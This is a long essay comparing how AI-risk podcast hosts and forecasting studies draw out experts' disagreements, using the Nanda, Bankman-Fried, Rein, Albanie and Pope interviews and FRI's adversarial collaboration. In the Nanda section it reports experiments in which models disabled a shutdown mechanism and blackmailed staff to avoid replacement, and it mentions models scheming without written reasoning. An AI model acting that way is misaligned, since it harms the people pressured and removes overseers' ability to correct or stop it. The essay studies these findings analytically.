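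Wiblin summarises like this throughout the conversation, which lets Nanda correct him when he gets something slightly wrong. Wiblin said that one part of a model may do two, three or four jobs, which makes it hard to interpret. Nanda mostly agreed, but said the confusion may come from how researchers look at the model. A model's state is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with very many dimensions. A concept such as refusing a request often corresponds to a direction in that space that doesn't line up with any single number. Researchers who look at the numbers one at a time therefore see a mixture of concepts that the right rotation would separate. This makes one source of confusion more tractable than Wiblin had suggested, although Nanda still expected researchers to find the right directions only approximately.

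Wiblin got his most revealing answer by asking for a complete list. He asked Nanda why the field wasn't on course to understand models fully, had him break down the difficulties, and then asked whether they had missed any. Nanda replied that interpretability researchers easily fool themselves, because many explanations fit the same observations. He gave one of his own papers as an example. He had started with a hypothesis and found what looked like good evidence, but later work showed that some of it was wrong. This was one reason he had come to trust techniques that outperform alternatives at a real task, such as discovering a goal that someone has deliberately trained into a model.

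That attributes part of his change of mind to the weaknesses of researchers, not only to the complexity of models. Of the reasons he gave in the first hour, it is the most likely to be one he hadn't already made familiar, but later work had exposed the mistake before he talked about it, so little of this was strictly new. The interview looks better when compared with what Nanda did next, because he had evidently meant what he told Wiblin. In December 2025 he described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that it could test on current models.

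The same conversation shows what a single objection can miss. Nanda described an experiment in which a model, told that it would be shut down before finishing some maths problems, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism. His colleague Sen Rajamanoharan read the model's written reasoning and found that it thought the user wanted it to finish the problems. When he told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the resistance disappeared. Wiblin had pointed out that Anthropic also found models willing to blackmail staff to avoid being replaced. Nanda answered that a model will also blackmail people to survive when told that it is human, and that it recommends self-preservation when asked to advise another AI. Wiblin took this as evidence against the idea that the model was trying to save itself.

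It does count against the idea that the model has a special attachment to its own existence as an AI. But a model that will blackmail people to protect whatever character it is playing could still be dangerous when it plays itself. Nanda said blackmail would be bad in any case, and that he saw it more as a risk of accidents than of misalignment. Wiblin could have asked Nanda what result would have convinced him that it was misalignment, but instead asked how far people can trust a model's written reasoning.

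That question went well, because Nanda's answer included developments that would change his conclusion and that someone could watch for. He guessed that reading models' reasoning would stay useful for another one to three years, unless companies let models think in numbers instead of words or models became able to scheme without writing anything down. When Wiblin suggested that it might be worth slowing AI progress somewhat to keep the reasoning readable, Nanda said he was "not a policy person" and spoke about companies' risk frameworks. He may have had no view, or he may have kept it to himself even though he had the right to cut it afterwards.

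### Sam Bankman-Fried

Wiblin's method depends on choosing good guests, so it works worst when he chooses a bad one. He interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in February 2022, the same month that the episode about the show's methods came out. 80,000 Hours (2022) released the interview in April. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and prosecutors had charged Bankman-Fried by mid-December.

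He was an odd guest by Wiblin and Harris's standards. He ran a large company and said he spent more than half his time on regulation, so he had many people to keep happy. He was also the biggest single source of money committed to projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. 80,000 Hours was part of that movement.

Wiblin opened the 80,000 Hours interview by introducing Bankman-Fried as a billionaire who slept on a beanbag at his office, lived with roommates and planned to give away almost everything. He asked why Bankman-Fried had taken such a risky route to doing good. Bankman-Fried had barely begun to answer when Wiblin finished his sentence with "Expected value?", meaning the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Bankman-Fried then argued that the world had good uses for at least $100 billion,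 so a donor should try for enormous gains.

Wiblin took the argument further than his guest had. He said a donor should want to be more or less "risk neutral", which means caring only about the average outcome. Suppose someone with $10 billion can bet it on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing. The average is 0.5 × $20 billion + 0.5 × $0 = $10 billion, the same as they had before, so a risk-neutral donor wouldn't mind either way. Wiblin said the bet would be madness for someone spending the money on themselves but "not so crazy" from an altruistic point of view, and Bankman-Fried replied, "Completely agree."

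The boldest version of Bankman-Fried's philosophy had therefore come from Wiblin, and nobody could tell how far Bankman-Fried would have gone by himself. It wasn't Wiblin's own view either. After the collapse, Wiblin explained that he had long thought extra billions would do less good than the first ones, especially in small fields. He would lean towards a certain $1 billion over a 10% chance of $15 billion, although the gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average. He also regretted not asking how a risky venture can leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried it.

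Wiblin raised a doubt that others had expressed, whether Bankman-Fried would really give the money away. Bankman-Fried replied that he had donated about $50 million to $100 million so far, and that people should check again in a year. This was a decent answer, because listeners then knew what to look for. But Wiblin then defended him, saying he couldn't imagine Bankman-Fried being tempted by fast cars or a yacht. Wiblin didn't follow up when Bankman-Fried conceded that he did "kind of like nice apartments".

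A critic in the discussion of a later forum post, *I think I made a mistake to publicly affiliate 80,000 Hours with SBF as much as we did*, accused the podcast of promoting Bankman-Fried with untrue information. Wiblin said he hadn't meant to mislead anyone about how Bankman-Fried lived. He had believed what he read in the press, and his guest hadn't contradicted him. In a friendly interview, a guest can let a flattering mistake stand without telling a lie. If Bankman-Fried had the usual right to review the episode, he had a second chance to correct the mistake.

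A tougher interviewer probably wouldn't have uncovered what was wrong at FTX just by asking him. That would have taken information from elsewhere, so Patel's practice of talking to a guest's colleagues would have been more useful here than his arguing.

But in the first few minutes of the interview, Bankman-Fried said that probably his biggest job was making sure that FTX didn't "become a shitshow as a company", the sort of unguarded remark that Wiblin expects from a relaxed guest. Wiblin replied that any large organisation has this difficulty, particularly one that has grown fast, and turned to Bankman-Fried's testimony before the US Senate. He could still have asked, in a friendly way, what Bankman-Fried was afraid would go wrong and who would notice if it did.

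80,000 Hours' *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) announced that the organisation would stop presenting Bankman-Fried as a positive example on its site. 80,000 Hours (2023) called having featured him a mistake and said it had begun to vet its case studies more thoroughly. *Our mistakes* adds that the organisation regrets parts of how it handled the podcast episode. Better vetting addresses whom to celebrate, but not how a host should handle the conversation with a guest.

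The case applies much better to some AI interviews than to others. Other researchers can test Nanda's claims about what interpretability can find, whatever they think of his character. But when the head of an AI company promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous, listeners have to judge whether that person will keep their word. A host who vouches for the guest, as Wiblin did for Bankman-Fried, makes that judgment harder.

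## Daniel Filan and the case for starting from the papers

Filan's guests come on AXRP to discuss research that listeners can read for themselves, so they seldom need a host to vouch for them. Filan has said that he also tries to "bring their underlying views about AI x-risk research into the open", including which lines of research they find promising. He once described the purpose of his interviews on his second podcast, The Filan Cabinet, as modelling the part of the world that consists of "other people's models of things", and the description fits AXRP just as well. By that standard, an episode succeeds if listeners could predict what the guest would say about a new case, whether or not the guest is right.

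Filan trained in the field, finishing his doctorate in 2024. According to METR's *Daniel Filan*, he managed research at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, before working on risk assessment at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. He reads his guests' papers to find out what the guests take for granted, whereas Patel mostly uses his guests' papers to build an objection.

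He has written little about how he does this, so the best evidence is his transcripts. He usually asks the guest to define the main term, restates the claim in his own words, and tests it against an awkward case. Then he asks what the result would show if it held up, and how the work would make a catastrophe less likely.

### From measuring AI to measuring danger

In *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan (2026) went through all of these steps with Rein, a researcher at METR. Rein and his colleagues had tried to put many years of AI progress on a single scale. They estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a person with the right skills would take.

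Filan asked for examples of tasks that take people seconds, minutes and hours. One of the shortest is to guess from the names of a few files which one contains a password. One of the longest, at roughly eight hours, is to repair a neural network after someone has scrambled the numbers it uses to represent words. Filan then asked whose time is used to measure a task's length. Rein said that METR finds people with relevant expertise and averages the times of those who succeed.

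That led Filan to an apparent flaw in METR's scale. People who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand might need a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple kind of differential equation might need about as long. The scale would rate the two tasks about the same, even though the equation seems harder because far fewer people can solve it. Rein replied that METR wants the scale to leave out expertise. Other benchmarks already test it, and models that can answer mathematical olympiad questions still fail at ordinary errands. METR is trying to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, although Rein's attempts to count actions directly hadn't yielded much.

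Even an incomplete summary was useful. Rein had given three reasons for testing mostly programming, and Filan forgot one when he repeated them. Rein supplied the missing reason (AI companies concentrate on programming too) and called it "the sketchiest of these", so listeners learned which reason he would give up first.

Rein said METR worries most about AI taking over AI research and making progress extremely fast. Filan asked what time horizon would show that this was happening. Rein suggested 40 hours, a working week, as a rough point at which METR would be much more concerned, but said "I think we don't really know". At the time of recording, in September 2025, he put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours. His best guess, made with very low confidence, was that horizons were doubling every four months. At that rate, reaching 40 hours would take a little over four doublings,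 or about 17 months.

Filan then asked whether METR's tasks cover everything AI needs to be good at to improve itself. If there were five such things, he said, an AI that could do four would be in a completely different position from one that could do all five. Rein called this "a pretty legit concern". He hoped that the tasks were varied enough for the results to predict how models would do at other things. METR could check this by setting aside tasks that differ systematically from the rest, but it hadn't done so. It had made rougher estimates for other kinds of work, and Rein recalled that models had a horizon of only a couple of minutes when they had to operate ordinary software by clicking around a screen. He said he was confused about why.

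The interview brought out the assumption that METR's tasks can stand in for whatever skills AI would need to speed up its own development. METR's paper already contained some evidence on this, because it reported that models do worse on messy tasks than length alone would predict. Filan raised that finding because he thought people had overlooked it. The interview connected it to the danger METR cares about, and Rein conceded that METR hadn't settled whether its tasks can stand in for those skills.

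Less than three weeks after the episode came out, METR (2026) published a clarification in which one of the paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Filan had evidently asked about real weak points, though he wasn't the only one to notice them, since the paper had attracted criticism for months.

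### What Google DeepMind's plan relies on

In April 2025, Google (2025) announced a long paper, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", whose first author is Rohin Shah. Filan (2025) interviewed one of Shah's co-authors about it in *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. Filan began by saying that most of the paper seemed pretty normal to anyone who knew the field, and asked what the point of it was.

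Albanie had worked mainly on the section about assumptions, so Filan took him through them in order. The authors assume, for instance, that AI development will stay within its current paradigm. Filan asked whether this would be false if companies stopped using transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Albanie said it wouldn't, because he defined the paradigm much more loosely, as any method that improves by learning and searching with more computing power. AI made by copying human brains would break the assumption.

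Filan asked how many years the arguments would hold, since nobody would expect the paradigm to last a thousand years. When Albanie said he didn't think the plan was anchored to 2030, Filan read him the passage in which the authors limit themselves to evidence about the next five years. "Okay, then I retract my previous objection," Albanie said. Few hosts could have corrected an author about his own paper, and the correction kept the conversation on what the authors had committed to.

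The important exchange concerned two assumptions that look harmless separately. One is that AI's abilities will grow fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort increase. The other is that AI may itself speed up research. If both are true, research effort could shoot up within weeks, and abilities would shoot up with it, even though they still grew smoothly relative to effort. Filan asked how anyone could then proceed step by step, testing each generation of AI and preparing safeguards for the next. He imagined Google DeepMind's staff needing new safeguards every three days, and then every day and a half. At some point people would be too slow, he said, and he asked whether AI wouldn't then have to do most of the safety work.

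Albanie said yes, if things were moving quickly, and called this "a fairly foundational component". Development would have to stop if nobody could be confident enough in the arrangement. Filan pointed out that the authors had called their approach "not primarily targeted at" automating safety research. Albanie answered that automation was "implicit in our plan" if AI development accelerates in that way.

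Shah, Albanie and their colleagues had therefore published both premises, and had briefly discussed using one trustworthy AI to help align its successor. But a reader could easily have thought the plan didn't depend on that help. Anyone who thinks AI can't be trusted with safety research will conclude that in the fast scenario the plan amounts to stopping. This is close to Yudkowsky's crux in the Patel interview, which was whether people could check an untrustworthy AI's alignment plan. Filan reached a similar question by asking how two paragraphs of a corporate paper fit together.

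Filan didn't ask who would do the stopping, or whether a company would stop while its competitors carried on. The plan needs an answer to these questions, but they aren't technical, and Albanie, a research scientist, may have had nothing to say about them.

### What Pope's optimism rests on

Filan (2023) interviewed Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, about shard theory, which Pope had developed with Alex Turner. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) explains their view that human values are influences on decisions, called shards, that are formed by rewards and become active in particular contexts. If seeing a friend smile is rewarding, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke, and the person becomes more inclined to have them in similar situations.

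Filan listed the theory's premises about the brain as he understood them and asked Pope to correct the list. The premises were that genes directly specify very little of a person's behaviour, and that the brain learns both by predicting what it will sense next and from rewards. Filan then added something he had "read as an implicit assumption", that these two kinds of learning are all that matters.

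Pope said they were most of it, and described an experiment in which rats had learned to run away from a device that sprayed very salty water into their mouths. When researchers injected the rats with a substance that made their bodies behave as if they badly needed salt, they immediately went to the sprayer, though it had never rewarded them. Filan observed that rewards therefore can't simply be strengthening and weakening behaviour. Pope thought the rats had learned to predict where salt was, and that their genes could make that place attractive when they needed salt. His view gave genes more control than the premises on Filan's list did.

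Filan's best question came later, when he used Pope's own theory to argue for a conclusion he described as "optimized for being different to your takeaway". If people's values depend on what they happen to learn and in what order, he argued, then nobody can predict the values an AI will form in training, and aligning it should be very difficult.

Pope disagreed, but most of his reasons were about deep learning. He argued that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and that wanting to remain good is a fairly simple one. He had also been giving OpenAI's models trick questions, such as whether to push a button that would make them hate humans, and the newer models gave much better answers. Pope said he hadn't posted the questions publicly, so this evidence, at least, was new to listeners.

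When Filan remarked that none of this seemed to rely much on shard theory, Pope largely agreed. He said the theory shows that the current way of training AI isn't doomed from the start but can't show much more, "because some humans are evil". A critic who spent the hour refuting shard theory would have removed one of Pope's reasons for optimism, but most of his optimism didn't depend on it.

So Filan turned to the other supporting arguments. Pope thought it was simpler for an AI to always be honest than to be honest only when a person might catch it lying. Filan answered that the simple policy could just as well be to do whatever people rate highly, and that honesty would then add complexity, because the AI would have to depart from that policy wherever the raters were wrong. Pope accepted that training pushes models towards high ratings, but said the important question was how they would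 then behave in situations unlike their training.

Pope and Filan discussed an AI that had learned to find its way to some cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When researchers moved the cheese, the AI still went to the upper right. Someone worried about misalignment would say it had learned the wrong goal. Pope thought it was still doing what it had done in training, and that this kind of consistency was the key to whether developers can "empirically stumble our way through this problem". He had now named something that his conclusion depends on and that researchers can test. They hadn't settled the question when Filan changed the subject, but they had got much further than they would have by arguing about brains.

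Near the end, Filan asked why Pope and his colleagues weren't trying to train AI the way children grow up. Pope replied that current training already resembles human learning closely enough, and that copying the brain further might be harmful, since people can overhaul their whole morality in private thought. His own project was a tool for detecting unexpected changes in a model's behaviour after further training. Many researchers who had never heard of shard theory could have chosen the same project.

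### What a paper leaves out

Comparing AXRP with The Filan Cabinet can't show how much Filan's reading contributes to his interviews. On The Filan Cabinet, which he started in 2022, he talks to people about whatever interests him. To release episodes faster, he decided to do less research before each one and not to publish transcripts, and he hoped not to lose "too much quality". He evidently thinks that research improves an interview, but the two shows also differ in their subjects and guests, and many subjects on the second show have no paper at the centre. Filan also started it partly to practise interviewing, so he may have become a better host of both.

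Starting from a paper also ties what a guest talks about to the paper's scope. Filan asked Albanie what information it would be dangerous for one AI to give another. Albanie said that the paper left this out and that he had no ready answer. He was probably being candid, but a guest who wanted to avoid a question could say the same. Albanie gave his own outlook mainly in the last fifteen minutes, after Filan asked how the work had changed his thinking. He said he had come to take the fastest scenarios more seriously and was learning about protecting models from theft.

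Filan didn't ask Rein, Albanie or Pope how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Someone could listen to the whole Albanie episode and learn exactly what the plan assumes without learning how worried its authors are. Wiblin learned how worried Shah was within minutes of starting their 80,000 Hours interview, where Shah was speaking only for himself.

Filan's expertise also has a drawback. He is careful to explain terms for listeners, but a host and guest from the same field can fail to question an assumption they share. When Rein said that AI taking over AI research "just seems broadly kind of scary", his reasons included the possibility that one organisation might gain enormous power. Filan didn't question any of his reasons, and instead asked whether METR was trying to forecast this moment or only to detect it.

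Albanie introduced the difficulties of having AI do safety research by saying, "As you are no doubt aware, there are many significant challenges". Filan already knew about them, so he suggested moving on to the next part of the paper. A host who knew less might have asked which challenge Albanie thought was most likely to make the plan fail.

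## The case for structured elicitation instead of interviews

Filan asked Rein, Albanie and Pope about different things, so nobody can tell from the transcripts how far they disagree. Patel's and Wiblin's interviews have the same limitation. A host also has to judge by intuition which disagreement to pursue, and a lively one may explain little of the gap between two researchers, as question E did for the imaginary researchers A and B.

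*Structured elicitation* avoids both problems by using a fixed procedure. Researchers ask everyone the same precisely worded questions and have them answer with numbers, including conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a catastrophe if some earlier event happens. They can then calculate which questions matter, even if those questions would be dull to listen to. The main attempt to do this for AI risk is by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

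### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged, so FRI tried again with fewer people and more time, using an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to establish what evidence would change each side's mind.

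*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of twenty-two people in April and May 2023. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

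The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with an FRI moderator. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

The two groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little to do with the concerned group's small fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after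 the release of GPT-4.

The two sides understood each other fairly well. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, each group's account of the other's arguments mostly matched the other's own. But a reader who commented on FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own list began with the opposite claim, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Perhaps each side thought the other's prediction was the one that needed a long chain of events.

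### Measuring how much a question matters

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. They estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. FRI then calculated the chance of catastrophe that their estimates implied if the answer was no.

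FRI scores such questions with two measures, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, explain in an appendix. *Value of information* is how far one person expects the answer to move them. *Value of discrimination* is how much closer together two people would be, on average, once they knew the answer. Both depend on a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, *q* and *r*:

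D(*q*, *r*) = *q* × log(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)).

This is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Rosenberg and colleagues prefer it to simple subtraction because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a move from 15% to 18%. If *t* is a person's present estimate of catastrophe, and *p*, *y* and *n* are again the chance of "yes", the chance of catastrophe if yes and the chance if no, then

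value of information = *p* × D(*y*, *t*) + (1 − *p*) × D(*n*, *t*).

For two people whose estimates are *a* and *b*, the disagreement is D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*), and

value of discrimination = disagreement now − [*w* × disagreement if yes + (1 − *w*) × disagreement if no].

Here *w* is a compromise between the two people's chances of "yes". To find it, one converts both chances to odds, multiplies them, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability.

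One can calculate a simpler version by hand, using differences in percentage points. B puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and the chance that the answer to question C is yes at 5%. A "yes" would raise B's estimate of catastrophe by 38 points and a "no" would lower it by 2, so B expects it to move by 0.05 × 38 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.8 points. That is much less than the 18 points B would move by adopting A's view of C, because B doesn't expect the answer to be yes.

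A and B are 27 points apart on the chance of catastrophe. They would be 14 points apart if the answer to question C were "yes", and 4 points apart if it were "no". With a compromise probability of about 19% for "yes", the expected gap is 0.19 × 14 + 0.81 × 4, or about 6 points. Question C would close more than three quarters of the gap on average. The same calculation for question E gives an expected gap of about 25 points.

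Someone with a very low estimate can't expect it to change much. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of later going above 1%, because that possibility alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%. FRI therefore also reports value of information as a share of the maximum, which is what the person would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

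### The best crux closed a twentieth of the gap

The table gives the median answers to five of the questions, all about what will happen by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't have to add up as one person's answers would.

| Question | Chance of "yes": concerned | Chance of "yes": sceptics | Catastrophe if yes / if no: concerned | Catastrophe if yes / if no: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
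| The US government requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
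| AI developers try to disable an expensive AI that has sought power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

The first row is the best evidence for structured elicitation. The two groups were 70 points apart on whether the government would require testing, yet learning the answer would not change the view of the typical member of either group. The same was true of whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, a common topic in arguments about AI.

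The participants also forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave it a lower probability than every concerned participant. But when FRI asked what such growth would imply, both groups were divided. Ten people said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near. Two people could argue about whether such growth was coming and never discover that they disagreed about what it would mean.

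The question most likely to bring the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. This question would bring 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant closer together than any other question would.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through one pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If the answer is yes, Blake's estimate rises to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%. If it is no, Blake's stays at about 0.2% and Yael's falls to 19.4%. The compromise chance of "yes" is 22%, so in the simplified version their expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 percentage points, down from 22.7. FRI's logarithmic measure gives a similar result, a reduction of about 5%.

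By this measure, the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks was about as good for Blake and Yael as question E was for A and B. Unexpectedly, bad news would push the two further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. They would get closer only if years went by without evaluators finding anything, and then almost entirely because Yael would become less worried.

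The question about alignment researchers would be expected to widen the disagreement between the groups. It names five people, including Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda. If three of them halved their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That is a crux by definition, but it explains very little, because someone still has to ask what would change Shah's mind, and an interviewer can do that.

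The Forecasting Research Institute argues that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would settle much, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This can't be a strict rule, because one question could settle most of an enormous disagreement if the two sides expect different answers to it. There may also have been better questions that nobody thought of, or perhaps no event before 2030 could reveal much about 2100. The results are also uncertain because each group had only eleven people. When the researchers checked how much the sceptics' ranking depended on who happened to take part, most of the order looked like chance. The forecasts date from spring 2023, so both groups might well answer differently now.

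### Disagreement about when

The groups were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. FRI also asked about a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The median probability that at least one of these would happen was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned.

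They differed mainly over timing. The concerned group put 35% on such an outcome before 2100 and very little after that. The sceptics put 7.6% on it before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% in the centuries after that. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, but a listener who heard only the figures of 20% and 0.12% would think the sceptics saw almost no danger in AI.

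Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups had different expectations about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also saw a deeper difference in starting points, with the sceptics assuming that the world usually changes slowly and the concerned group reasoning from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. These conclusions are plausible, but the researchers drew them partly from what participants wrote and said, and couldn't have reached them from the probabilities alone. The study was published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), with a subtitle about exploring "the limits of adversarial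 collaboration".

### Asking more people

Other projects fall between a podcast and a forecasting study. In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed five prominent researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson (Bergal 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*). The interviewers meant to ask only about reasons for optimism, but the conversations also covered when AGI would arrive and what safety researchers should be doing.

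One of the interviewees summarised four of the conversations in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from AI longtermists*. All four researchers were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk, expected the problem to become easier once people knew more about powerful AI, and expected ordinary machine learning researchers to work on it as the evidence grew. These views are good candidates for cruxes, but with no pessimists for comparison, there was no way to tell how much of the disagreement they explained. In the discussion of *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a reader questioned a statement that Shah had given an "unusually large (90%)" chance that AI would be safe without extra effort, pointing out that this was a claim about other people as well as about Shah. An interview with Shah can establish what he thinks, but showing that his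 view is unusual requires asking others the same question.

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, got closer to this in February and March 2022 by interviewing 97 AI researchers. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of them at random from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences and added five on recommendation. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning Gates followed a script but could depart from it. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* covers an early batch of eleven, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Analysts later tagged common responses to count them.

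Gates reported that few people replied to the invitation and that those who did were probably friendlier than average, so the sample was not fully random. But the email didn't mention AI safety, so it shouldn't have attracted only people who already cared about the subject.

*Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that 51% said, five to six months later, that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. FRI's participants spent far longer and hardly changed their views. But Gates asked people whether their beliefs had changed at all, while FRI measured how much one number changed. Many of Gates's interviewees may also have been thinking seriously about these arguments for the first time, whereas FRI had chosen people who already disagreed. The result still suggests that an interviewer who explains the arguments in order to ask about them can change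 the opinion they are trying to record.

Severin Field took the opposite approach in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek resources and resist being shut down. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. We can't tell from the survey whether ignorance makes people unconcerned or unconcerned people don't read about the subject. But FRI's sceptics listed instrumental convergence among the best arguments against their view and still ended at 0.12%, which is a reason to doubt that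 ignorance is the whole explanation.

A single survey also can't show whether people change their minds when they said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants predicted how they would react to events by 2030, and nobody yet knows if they were right. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking people again once the outcomes are known. *About FRI* lists panels of experts and skilled forecasters among the institute's current work. One of these, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began in 2025 and repeatedly questions the same people, so researchers could eventually compare participants' predictions about their own beliefs with what they later believed.

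### What nobody thought to list

The strongest argument for interviews is that fixed questions can't uncover a crux nobody thought to ask about. FRI's own work supports this. A participant's suggestion led to the survey that showed how close the groups' views were over a thousand-year horizon. But none of the survey's questions could explain why the sceptics, who expected powerful AI by 2100, thought it would take until 2450 to displace humans.

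The researchers reread the sceptics' explanations and called three of the sceptics. The sceptics said that many important tasks would still need people, that physical abilities would lag behind mental ones, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. Two of them said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data roughly the way humans do. This possible crux emerged in a conversation after the forecasting was over.

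People may also divide up the world so differently that no common list suits them. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* makes this point about FRI's method, and adds that people find it easier to correct a flawed model than to build their own. That is a good argument for Patel's habit of telling guests what he thinks. The interviewer behind *Big Picture AI Safety* talked to 17 AI safety experts because many of their ideas "are not written down anywhere".

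Even when a crux makes the list, the wording of the question may fail to capture it. Both of FRI's groups considered instrumental convergence important, but a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it had no value for the median member of either. One participant objected that everything depended on who would judge the demonstrations, and others thought such results would be easy to produce. An interviewer could have asked what demonstration would be convincing. Two people may also picture different events from the same question. Told to suppose that an AI has resisted shutdown, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic imagines something that only technically meets the definition.

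*Conditional Trees* contains the best evidence that interviews and numbers work well together. McCaslin and two colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked each person for their probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and the reasons for it. Then they asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by some date and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, made it more concrete and said what their probability would be if it happened. Each interviewee repeated this for two later dates, and many said it had made them think in new ways.

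The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then compared 13 of these with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the ten, and those about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative. The website questions are a weak comparison, since users mostly choose questions that interest them and aren't looking for signs of extinction. But anyone who wants to replace interviews with questionnaires has to explain where the questions will come from.

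The interviews also produced weak questions, which only the scoring exposed. One, about AI making purchases by itself, had almost no value for the superforecasters. The scores depend on who gives them. The most informative question for the experts was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. It scored about 15% of the maximum for them, but only 0.4% for the superforecasters. FRI would have liked more experts to do the scoring, but experts who were happy to be interviewed were much less willing to fill in the probabilities afterwards.

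## Whether preparation draws out anything new

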